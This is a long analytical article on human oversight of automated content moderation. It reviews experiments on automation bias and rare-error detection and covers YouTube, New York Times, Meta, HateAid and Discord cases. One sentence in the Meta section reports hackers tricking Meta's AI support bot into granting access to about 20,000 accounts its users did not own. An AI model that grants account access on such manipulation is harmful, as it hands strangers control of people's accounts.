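People miss the machine's mistakes partly because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to software. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people act on a system's wrong advice and overlook problems it fails to flag. A moderator might confirm a mistaken removal, or barely look at a threat because the classifier gave it a low score.

The same report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably. A moderation tool therefore encourages reviewers to confirm removals if confirming takes one click but reversing requires them to pick a rule and write a note.

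Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested how people handle a language model's mistakes about illegal posts. They analysed answers from 450 people in Germany. Each person saw 12 invented social media posts, two of which broke German criminal law, and had to report the illegal ones, choose the law that applied and explain their choice.

One group had no AI help. A second saw one law that the AI suggested, with a short reason. A third saw arguments for and against several laws, with none preselected. Each person with AI help got correct advice on one illegal post and deliberately wrong advice on the other.

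When the AI was wrong, 46% of the people who saw a single suggestion still chose the correct law. In the third group, which saw arguments for and against, 74% did, even though the wrong law came with the strongest supporting arguments. Participants had the most trouble with plausible mistakes, such as suggesting the law on incitement when the law on hate speech applied. They noticed irrelevant suggestions more easily.

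When the AI was right, 87% of the people given a single suggestion chose the correct law, compared with 82% of those given arguments. That gap could be due to chance. If it is real, the arguments produce more correct answers overall only if the AI is wrong in more than about 14% of cases.

If the AI were wrong 3% of the time, people shown a single suggestion would be right about 85% of the time and people shown arguments about 82%, while someone who accepted every suggestion would be right 97% of the time. Review can therefore make a fairly accurate system worse. This calculation assumes people would behave the same way if the AI made fewer mistakes, which they may not. The participants were ordinary users with little legal training, so professional moderators would presumably do better.

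The experiment is also relevant to whether reviewers should have to give reasons. All participants had to mark the relevant parts of the law and cite evidence from the post, yet more than half of those given a single wrong suggestion still chose the wrong law. The requirement may have prevented some errors, but the experiment had no group without it for comparison. A company that wants written reasons should at least require them for confirmations as well as reversals, because requiring them only for reversals would discourage reviewers from correcting the software.

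### Explanations from the software

Another common proposal is to have the software explain its decisions, but the results for moderation are mixed. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested explanations with professional moderators, which few researchers have done. Structured explanations reduced decision time by 7.4%, or about two seconds on a 30-second decision. Generic explanations made no difference to speed, and the moderators often ignored them. The faster decisions may be no more accurate.

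*BiasX* (2023) found that AI-written explanations of the prejudice a post implied helped people recognise toxic posts that were hard to identify. Explanations written by experts helped even more, which suggests that the quality of the explanation matters a lot. People also took considerably longer, so the researchers suggest showing explanations only for difficult posts.

Explanations that highlight the words behind a classifier's score seem less useful. Lai and colleagues cite a study titled *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*. That finding makes sense, because if a classifier wrongly removes a post that condemns a slur, highlighting the slur draws the reviewer's attention to the word that caused the error, when the reviewer needs to notice the rest of the post.

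### Hiding the verdict and showing the evidence

A platform can also show reviewers the evidence but hide the software's verdict. The best test of this comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate.

The AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It did this up to 50 times for each sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that reached the most common verdict. On 1,918 sentences, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people.

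But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote among several people was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, which supports the assumption behind the two-threshold rule that sending uncertain cases to people helps.

In a new round, the researchers divided raters into ten separate groups and gave nine of them different parts of the AI's output. These were the results for individual raters on the 280 difficult sentences:

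| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% correct | Clearly worse than with no help |

With the full output, raters followed the AI whether it was right or wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly improved, even though they had been warned repeatedly that the AI could be mistaken. The quotations improved accuracy when the AI was right and didn't reduce it when the AI was wrong. Showing raters two opposing AI arguments didn't help, and they may have ignored them.

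These results changed in a later round, after many raters had gained experience. Raters without help were then right 82.7% of the time on the full set. The quotations no longer improved raters' accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate.

Jain and colleagues also report that a majority vote among people with quotations raised the combined accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of that gain may be due to practice, because the two figures come from different rounds. The comparison between the ten groups is better evidence that the quotations helped, because it was within a single round.

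*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* offers further support from court cases in which the defendant hasn't responded.

In this 2026 study, people had an assistant that pointed them to the relevant passages in the court documents. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88%, and most checks took 24% to 34% less time. For one kind of serious error, the share of faulty claims that people rejected rose by 33 points.

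For moderation, this suggests showing reviewers the earlier messages in a conversation, the relevant rule or the original of a matched image, but not the score. The benefit might be smaller because moderators judge meaning as well as facts. Jain's raters also spent about four minutes on each sentence in the experiment with different kinds of help, and few moderators have that long.

A compromise is to reveal the machine's verdict only after the reviewer has made a first decision. The reviewer can then reconsider if the two differ, and the company still has a record of the reviewer's independent decision. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this approach reduced overreliance on the machine.

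### When mistakes are rare

Even a reviewer who never sees the machine's verdict may miss its mistakes because they are so rare. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

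*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before they reported one. The average shift was 1.80 standard deviations, which is very large, though small studies with striking results may have inflated it. People's ability to distinguish targets from other items hardly changed. Professional radiologists and security officers showed no reliable advantage over novices.

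Most of the rare targets in these studies appeared in 2% to 5% of images, close to the invented error rate of 3%. But moderation differs from searching for a hidden object. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories, they began to include more borderline items in a category when it became rare. This tended to happen when nobody told them whether their answers were right, which is probably the normal situation for moderators. So moderators might miss rare mistakes or start to see mistakes in reasonable decisions, and the company would have to measure both.

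Giving reviewers more time may not be enough to help them catch more mistakes. In visual search, simply making people wait before they answer hasn't worked reliably. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and attributed most missed rare targets to drifting attention, which a longer wait wouldn't necessarily fix. However, *Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, and suggests that only more time and attention may help.

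None of these experiments tested whether moderators make better decisions if they have three minutes instead of one. Extra time seems most useful if moderators can use it for things like reading the conversation or looking up an unfamiliar word.

### Planting items to keep people alert

Planted items can improve performance as well as measure it. Many countries use them in airport security. Software inserts a fake gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and immediately tells the screener who spots it that it was a test. In the US, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

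Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested probe trials with students who searched for letters on a screen. They mixed in extra images that contained a target, and showed the students where the target was after they answered. In one experiment with 32 participants, this raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant rise in false alarms.

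In another experiment, people searched for both a T and an O, but for some of them all the planted targets were the same letter. Those people got better at finding that letter but not the other one. A platform that plants only wrongly removed medical photographs therefore shouldn't expect its reviewers to get better at recognising quoted slurs.

The method also needs many planted items. The students saw 50 for every 150 or 250 real images. At the lower rate, a moderator who reviews 1,000 decisions a day would have to review 200 more. A company could plant far fewer and still measure sensitivity over several weeks, but the items would probably do less to keep people alert. The company also shouldn't plant extra child abuse images just to test people, because seeing them harms reviewers.

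Caruso and colleagues found that the bias against reporting rare targets was stronger when people learned after every image whether they were right. Reviewers who constantly see that the software was correct may likewise stop expecting mistakes. It seems safer to give immediate feedback only on the planted items, as Becker and colleagues did.

Planted items might increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's team tried several ways to help people find more rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. Visual search research gives planted items decent support, but they still need a proper trial with moderators.

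### Adding a second reviewer

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how a company combines the two answers. In the example with 10,000 decisions, each reviewer catches 60% of the 300 mistakes and wrongly reverses 1% of the correct decisions. If reviewers work independently, the results are:

| Rule | Mistakes caught | Correct decisions reversed | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 300 |
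| One reviewer | 180 | 97 | 217 |
| Two reviewers, either can reverse | 252 | 193 | 241 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to reverse | 108 | 1 | 193 |
| Majority of three | 194 | 3 | 109 |

Letting either of two reviewers reverse a decision catches the most mistakes but leaves more errors in total than using a single reviewer. If both must agree, the second reviewer only has to check the 277 decisions that the first wants to reverse. This adds very little work but misses most of the software's mistakes. Following the majority of three reviewers works best overall, but it takes at least twice as many reviews as using one.

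These figures are too optimistic if reviewers miss the same mistakes. Suppose 60 of the 200 planted mistakes involve a dialect that none of the reviewers understand. The first reviewer catches 120 of the other 140, and a second catches about 17 of the 20 that the first missed. Together they find 137, or 69%, instead of the 84% expected if their misses were independent. Adding a speaker of the dialect would help more than adding a third reviewer with the same background as the first two.

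The experimental evidence is fairly encouraging. Jain and colleagues found that individual raters with quotations were right 75% of the time on the study's difficult sentences, and a majority vote was right 85% of the time. Becker and colleagues cite one visual search study in which adding a second searcher reduced the problem of rare targets and another in which it didn't.

### When the software is biased

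A reviewer who is good at catching individual mistakes may still miss a pattern. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI system designed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated.

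The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic one. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

The overseers didn't correct the biased system, but not necessarily because they trusted the AI too much. In an earlier account of the project, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that they "largely ignored AI advice". Both accounts could be true if the overseers followed the two systems equally rarely, in which case the main problem would be that they relied on their own prejudices.

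Moderators would probably face the same difficulty. If a classifier removes too many posts in one dialect, each removal may look defensible on its own. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares error rates between groups, and random checks that sample each group separately are much better for this than reviewing one post at a time.

### Does human oversight work at all?

Results like these led the legal and technology scholar Ben Green to criticise laws that rely on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that the vast majority of research finds that people cannot provide the protection these policies promise. He also thinks the policies create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for bad algorithms.

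His second point applies well to moderation. A company can say that a person confirmed every report to the police even if it has never measured how many mistakes its reviewers catch, and the EU's rule on prior human confirmation doesn't require it to measure this.

The broadest evidence on his first point is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined results from more than 100 experiments. It compared people working with AI against either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

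A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), also found an average loss, which was larger at 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents found the studies and extracted the results with very little human involvement, so the figure deserves some caution until people have checked it.

Both analyses set a demanding standard by comparing people working with software against whichever of the two is more accurate alone. If software alone is right 90% of the time, people alone 80%, and people with software 87%, the combination counts as a failure, even though the software made the people much more accurate. This is still the right comparison for a platform that could let the software decide by itself, because adding people in this example would cost money and lower accuracy.

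### When people know something the model doesn't

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. Jain's experiment fits this pattern. Replacing the AI's verdicts with people's would have lowered accuracy if done for every sentence, but it raised accuracy on the sentences where the AI was unsure.

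Many experiments may also underestimate how well professionals catch mistakes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four, experts did the kind of work they normally do. Many of the other nine used online workers who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and who earned more by finishing quickly.

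This is a good reason not to assume that moderators will perform as badly as online volunteers. But moderators with strict quotas also have a reason to finish quickly, and they may be reviewing posts from countries they know little about.

Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine want the EU to require tests of human oversight. In their own experiment, people didn't learn to disregard an algorithm's bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. But they mention child welfare professionals who did correct an algorithm's wrong advice.

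People are most likely to catch a moderation mistake when they have information the software lacked. A reviewer who knows that a supposed insult is a local football chant can correct a high-confidence classification in seconds. Google's reviewers had no such information about Mark's medical photographs.

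## What happened when platforms changed the share of human review

Experiments can measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes, but they can't show what happens when a service with millions of users suddenly has far fewer reviewers. The evidence for that comes from companies that made the change. None of them did it as an experiment, and they supplied most of the figures themselves.

### YouTube in 2020

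When the Covid-19 pandemic began, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home. Until then, software had flagged possible violations and people had checked them. Reviewers found that millions of flagged videos every quarter broke no rules, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). With fewer reviewers, the company could either remove only what people had time to check or let the software remove many videos without human review. It chose the second option, knowing that the software would remove some acceptable videos. It accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety.

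April to June 2020 was the first full quarter under this arrangement. YouTube removed 11.4 million videos that quarter, and software first detected 95% of them, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). The other numbers below are from YouTube's report, as cited in TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

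| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | About half as many | 11.4 million |
| Removed for violent extremism | About 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

People appealed only about 3% of removals in either quarter, so the reinstatements don't show whether half of all removals were wrong, or whether the error rate had at least doubled. The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of all removals, compared with roughly 0.7% in the previous quarter. Nobody knows how many of the other 11 million removals were mistakes. If 10% were, YouTube wrongly removed another 1.1 million videos without restoring them.

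The appeals also replaced very little of the reviewers' earlier work. If reviewers normally cleared two million flagged videos a quarter, the least that "millions" could mean, successful appeals restored less than a tenth as many. The software probably wouldn't have removed all two million by itself, since it presumably rated some as less likely to break the rules. Still, a reviewer who clears a video before removal helps people who would never have appealed.

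YouTube limited the damage by issuing fewer strikes and assigning extra staff to appeals. It usually issues strikes for violations, which can lead to the loss of a channel, but when software removed a video without human review, YouTube issued a strike only if it was very confident that the video broke its rules. It removed about two million channels in each quarter, according to Tubefilter, although comment removals tripled to 2.1 billion.

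The two quarters are not directly comparable. YouTube reduced human review and widened the range of videos it removed at the same time, so either change could have caused the extra mistakes. The first quarter already included the beginning of the pandemic. People stuck at home may have uploaded different videos, and those who lost a video without getting a strike had less reason to appeal. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, that June YouTube also stopped counting complaints about things like age restrictions as appeals.

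The size of the increase also depends on the quarter used for comparison. YouTube removed almost 9 million videos in the same quarter of 2019, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020). Removals rose by only 27% from that quarter.

Even so, a fourfold rise in reinstated videos is hard to explain without an increase in wrongful removals, which YouTube had expected. The figures don't show how many harmful videos stayed up in either quarter, so there is no way to tell whether viewers were safer.

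### The New York Times checks a sample

The New York Times reduced human review much more gradually. Its moderators used to read every comment before publication. In June 2017 the newspaper launched a tool, built with the Google-backed technology incubator Jigsaw, that estimates how likely moderators are to reject each comment. The tool sorts comments by this estimate, and moderators then check a sample from different parts of the range.

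*Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* (Rajadesingan, 2026) compared 12 randomly chosen months from the three years before the change with the same months four years later. The newspaper had mainly used the AI tool to allow more discussion. After adjustment for factors such as article length, the share of articles open for comments rose from 9% to 25% overall, and from 12% to 27% for articles on contentious social issues.

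To see whether quality suffered, Rajadesingan took 120,000 published comments on social issues and had classifiers score them. The differences were small:

| Share of published comments that the classifiers rated as | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to be rejected | 27.3% | 26.9% |
| Inflammatory | 30.5% | 29.4% |
| Insubstantial | 26.0% | 27.1% |
| Toxic | 1.9% | 2.9% |

This is encouraging, especially since the newspaper published comments on far more articles. But comments in the business section got worse on nearly every measure, while those in the world news section improved or stayed about the same.

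The classifiers are a weak point. Jigsaw made them too, and trained them on the decisions of the newspaper's own moderators. They may even be the models the newspaper uses. If the moderation tool doesn't recognise some kind of insult, a closely related classifier will probably also miss it, and the comments will look fine. The toxicity classifier also misclassified 13% of the comments that people checked by hand, so its results are weak evidence of a rise of one percentage point.

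The first row of the table contains a more interesting result. In the earlier period, moderators had read and approved every one of the published comments, yet the classifier predicted that they would probably have rejected 27% of them. A newspaper that let this classifier decide alone, with a threshold of 0.5, would have thrown out more than a quarter of the comments that its moderators wanted to publish on these articles. (Rajadesingan didn't test this particular classifier against human judgements, because outsiders can't see the moderators' decisions.)

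The study's main gap is that nobody outside the newspaper can count the good comments it rejected, because only published comments are public. The study also had no similar newspaper without the tool for comparison, and American politics and the newspaper's readership changed a lot in those years. Rajadesingan therefore treats the results as correlations.

The Times could also close an article to comments if it lacked moderators, an option that a social media company doesn't have. For many articles, the alternative to partly automated review was no discussion, which makes a few more mistakes easier to accept.

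### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

YouTube described its 2020 arrangement as a response to an emergency, but emergency automation may be hard to give up. A former member of Meta's nudity team, writing for Checkstep, which sells moderation software, recalls that the team received more than a million reported items a day between 2020 and 2022. The writer says no team would volunteer to undo automation after watching it clear a backlog like that.

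Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside companies. These include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on reports to the police and appeals against disabled accounts.

By June, language models had already taken over about half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Financial Times reported this, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, and said that Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the reason. (The 90% refers to reviews, not to staff, despite the headline of Hutchinson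 (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*.)

Meta says its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. These figures are the company's main evidence for its claim that quality has improved.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using the model. If those reviewers' decisions count as the correct answers, the model can't score higher than they do. The "humans" who made more mistakes than the model are therefore presumably ordinary reviewers, perhaps contractors with strict quotas. Meta doesn't say who they were, how many posts it tested or what it counted as a mistake. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) adds that the company hasn't said which languages the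 tests covered, and that nobody outside Meta has checked the results.

The languages matter a great deal, as this invented example shows. It gives exactly the improvement Meta reports:

| Posts | Share of all posts | Human mistakes | AI mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large languages | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| Small languages | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 8.7% |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, but 50% more on posts by people who use small languages. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. This coverage figure doesn't measure how well the models process each language.

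It's also unclear whether Meta means fewer mistakes in total or fewer per removal. These differ because a system that finds 10% more violations will remove more posts. If people get 10% of removals wrong and the AI gets 8.7% wrong, the error rate falls by 13%, but the total number of wrongful removals falls by only about 6%.

Meta reported larger gains in March, when it said that in tests on adult sexual solicitation, AI caught twice as much violating content as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If Meta measured mistakes the same way in both cases, an average of 13% means that the gains in other areas must be much smaller, and the AI may do worse than people in some of them. Meta gave the same 13% and 10% in June and in November, when it called them the results of its "latest tests", so either the models hadn't improved in five months or the company was repeating old numbers.

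Even a fair test of AI against people wouldn't show how much human review to keep, because a company could also have people check only the cases where the model is unsure. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, that combination worked better than either AI or people alone. Meta hasn't published a comparison that includes it.

### Meta's measurements before the change

Meta's regular measurement of precision is a better source than the two percentages. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so by Meta's own account about one removal in ten was a mistake. The old mixture of classifiers and reviewers was therefore far from perfect, and staff complaints about wrongful removals don't by themselves prove that the new system is worse.

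Meta also states the same result more flatteringly, as less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both statements can be true because Meta removes less than 1% of posts. But 0.1% of 100 billion posts would be 100 million wrongful removals, and Meta counts hundreds of billions of posts in a quarter.

The measurement seems fairly careful. People label a sample of removals, and Meta gives a 95% interval. Sometimes a second person checks the label, and a third settles disagreements. The measurement covers most removals but not all, and like any measure of precision, it leaves out violations the company missed.

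Meta updates these figures in its half-yearly *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so outsiders can follow them as AI takes over more reviews. But the figures can also shift when Meta changes how it measures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. The company attributes the rise to better training for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples, so the amount of nudity may not have changed.

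In the same report, Meta says it will start using AI to help measure how common violations are. This could cause a similar jump, or hide a real one if the AI misses the same violations as Meta's moderation software. Publishing human and AI results side by side for at least a year would help.

The report also mentions a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled the number of false positives for a "very brief" period. Human reviewers make mistakes too, but they rarely all start making the same one at once. When software handles a larger share of decisions, a company needs to detect such failures within hours, and quarterly averages are much too slow for that.

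### What Meta's employees say

In November 2026, Meta employees gave the Guardian a much less favourable account, summarised in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said that the AI often misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removes posts it should leave alone. They described "skeleton teams" with two-thirds or even half of their former staff. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

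They also said users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected, even if they know someone at the company. Meta replied that people can appeal, and rejected claims that it enforces its rules based on political affiliation.

The employees were anonymous and may fear for their jobs. People inside a company also mostly hear about the cases that went wrong, so they can't work out the average error rate from what they hear. But they are well placed to know whether a team still exists. Their account is also compatible with Meta's percentages, because the AI could make fewer mistakes on average while the remaining ones become harder to fix, as the example with small languages shows.

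Weak evidence from users points in the same direction. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks digital censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. Infobae rightly warns that these are only the cases one organisation could document, and that they don't prove that each decision was wrong or that AI made it. More people may also have reported to the group because it had become better known. The handling of appeals is more worrying. Users said they had appealed in 296 cases, but only 98 of these had a documented response, and it isn't clear whether a person wrote any of the responses.

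Meta has promised that people will keep making the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but this doesn't help users whose appeals never reach a person. In June the Oversight Board recommended clearer explanations for disabled accounts and more effective appeals, with human review in difficult cases.

Replacing support staff with AI also has risks. Earlier in the year, hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to accounts they didn't own. This affected about 20,000 Instagram accounts, according to Hutchinson. An employee might have fallen for the same trick, but probably wouldn't have done so thousands of times.

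### Who complains in the EU

The EU requires large platforms to publish figures on complaints. By the European Commission's count, users contested 165 million decisions over two years and won 30% of the time. The contested decisions were about 1% of all decisions, assuming platforms made decisions throughout that period at the 2026 rate in the Commission's database. The uncontested decisions could be more or less accurate, so the figures are not a reliable check on what companies claim about their own accuracy.

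Those who complain aren't a random 1% either, partly because the process can be difficult. HateAid's *Rights without reach* found that reporting an illegal threat on Facebook took at least 15 clicks as a legal violation, compared with five under the company's own rules. In a test by the organisation das NETTZ, cited by HateAid, people abandoned 27% of the reports they started through the channels for illegal content. YouTube offered no internal complaint procedure for people who had reported a comment, so none of its decisions on those reports were overturned through internal complaints, however bad they were.

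HateAid, a German organisation that supports people who face abuse online, tried to avoid some of these problems by making the reports itself. Between April 2024 and July 2025, it reported 301 posts and comments on five platforms. Its lawyers first checked that each was very likely illegal, so a decision to leave one up was probably a false negative. When a platform refused to remove something, HateAid often filed a complaint, and it filed 134 in total.

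| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed after the first report, all platforms | 44% | 47% |
| Successful complaints, all platforms | 24% | 7% |
| Removed after the first report, Facebook | 65% | 41% |
| Successful complaints, Facebook | 37.5% | 6% |

The success rate for complaints can fall because a platform has become better at handling first reports. Mostly doubtful cases then reach the complaint stage, so more complaints should fail. That might explain a little of the overall decline, but it can't explain Facebook's. Facebook removed much less after the first report in 2025, which should have left more clear mistakes to correct, yet it corrected almost none.

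Facebook also decided complaints much faster in 2025, handling 94% within three days, whereas half had taken more than a week in 2024. Perhaps the company was giving each complaint less attention. But Meta had also loosened its rules on hateful content in January 2025, and moderators following looser rules would reject more complaints even if they read them carefully. The company isn't supposed to apply looser rules to illegal content, though HateAid found comments on Facebook in 2025 that were very similar to ones the platform had removed a year earlier.

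HateAid suspects that TikTok and X automated many decisions without saying so. In 2024 TikTok answered 76% of the complaints in exactly 30 minutes. X decided 88% of complaints within an hour, although it says that people oversee all of them. Deciding complaints solely by automated means would violate the DSA. The timing doesn't prove that this happened, because a reviewer can judge a short insult in under a minute, and TikTok's system might send out answers every half hour. HateAid couldn't see whether people or software made the decisions.

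The organisation says its results aren't representative. It chose the content, its own lawyers decided what was illegal, and some percentages for single platforms rest on very few cases. The study is still useful because it covers what happens to illegal posts that stay up, which platforms' removal statistics leave out.

### Four success rates from the same 50 cases

HateAid also took 50 cases to the independent dispute bodies set up under the DSA. Half had no decision after at least 90 days, normally the legal limit. In 20 of the other 25 cases, the bodies confirmed that the content was illegal and asked the platform to remove it. In four, the platform had already removed the content, and one request failed. The platforms followed 13 of the 20 decisions.

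One could describe these results in at least four ways:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| HateAid's wins among cases that still needed a decision | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| HateAid's wins among all closed cases | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| HateAid's wins among all cases it filed | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Content removed after a win, among all cases it filed | 13 of 50 (26%) |

The first figure makes the platforms look very bad, and the last makes the dispute bodies look almost useless. The Commission's figure for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok is the same kind of calculation as the second row, and shows that the bodies overturned 52% of decisions in the cases they closed. HateAid's lawyers only brought cases they expected to win, so its 80% doesn't mean that platforms treated it worse than other people.

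The choice of dispute body mattered at least as much. User Rights, in Germany, agreed with HateAid in every case it closed and usually got the platform to act within three weeks. The Austrian body decided one of 14 cases and the Maltese body none of 11, so 24 of those 25 cases produced no ruling on whether the platform had made a mistake.

### Cleared by a person but still banned

In about a third of HateAid's successful cases, the content stayed online even though a qualified person had decided it was illegal. Platforms can lawfully ignore these outside bodies. But a company can also fail to carry out its own reviewers' decisions, as seems to have happened in 2026 at Discord, a chat service with more than 200 million monthly users.

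That summer, people complained that Discord had permanently banned them for posting harmless pictures with grids, such as chessboards and Minecraft inventory screens. Discord compares images with known child abuse material and flags those that are similar. The company admitted the mistake in a public thread. *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, a post by donn, reproduces part of it. According to the thread, such comparisons can flag harmless images, so an employee always checks flagged items before the company acts.

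Discord still banned people for posting harmless images. Its technology chief, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, blamed a bug that had affected accounts since May. The bug hit about 200 people who had posted grid-like pictures and about 8,000 who had posted other harmless images, according to The Verge's *Discord accidentally banned over 8,000 people for posting grids*. Discord has since restored the accounts.

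Checkstep says that reviewers had cleared some of these users' images, but that their decisions never reached the system that enforces bans, and that nobody noticed for two months. The company has a product to sell, and it wrongly attributes all of the roughly 8,200 bans to grid images. Still, its explanation fits Discord's own description of a bug in a process that was supposed to include human review.

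If Checkstep is right, the reviewers made correct decisions that the system did not apply, so none of the usual tests of human review would have found the problem. Planting known mistakes in their queue would have shown that they were good at their job, and a second reviewer would only have added another correct decision with no effect.

A company can catch this kind of failure by regularly comparing the list of users whom reviewers have cleared with the list of banned accounts. Anyone still on both lists after an hour or so needs attention. The comparison requires no judgement about the images, so software can do it for every case. The company can also run a harmless test account through the whole process, from flag to review, and then try to log in.

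The error rate is harder to judge because it depends on how many accounts Discord banned for suspected abuse material over the same two months. The 8,000 wrongful bans would be about one in five if there were 40,000 such bans in total, but fewer than one in a hundred if there were a million. Windows Central calls 8,000 a very small number compared with Discord's 200 million users, but nearly all of those users never had an image flagged.

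Discord published its explanation after a week of public complaints from many users about the grid images. The roughly 8,000 people banned over other pictures had no such obvious pattern to point to. Someone banned over a single holiday photograph can't easily tell that thousands of others have the same problem, and may not want to say publicly that a company has linked them to child abuse.
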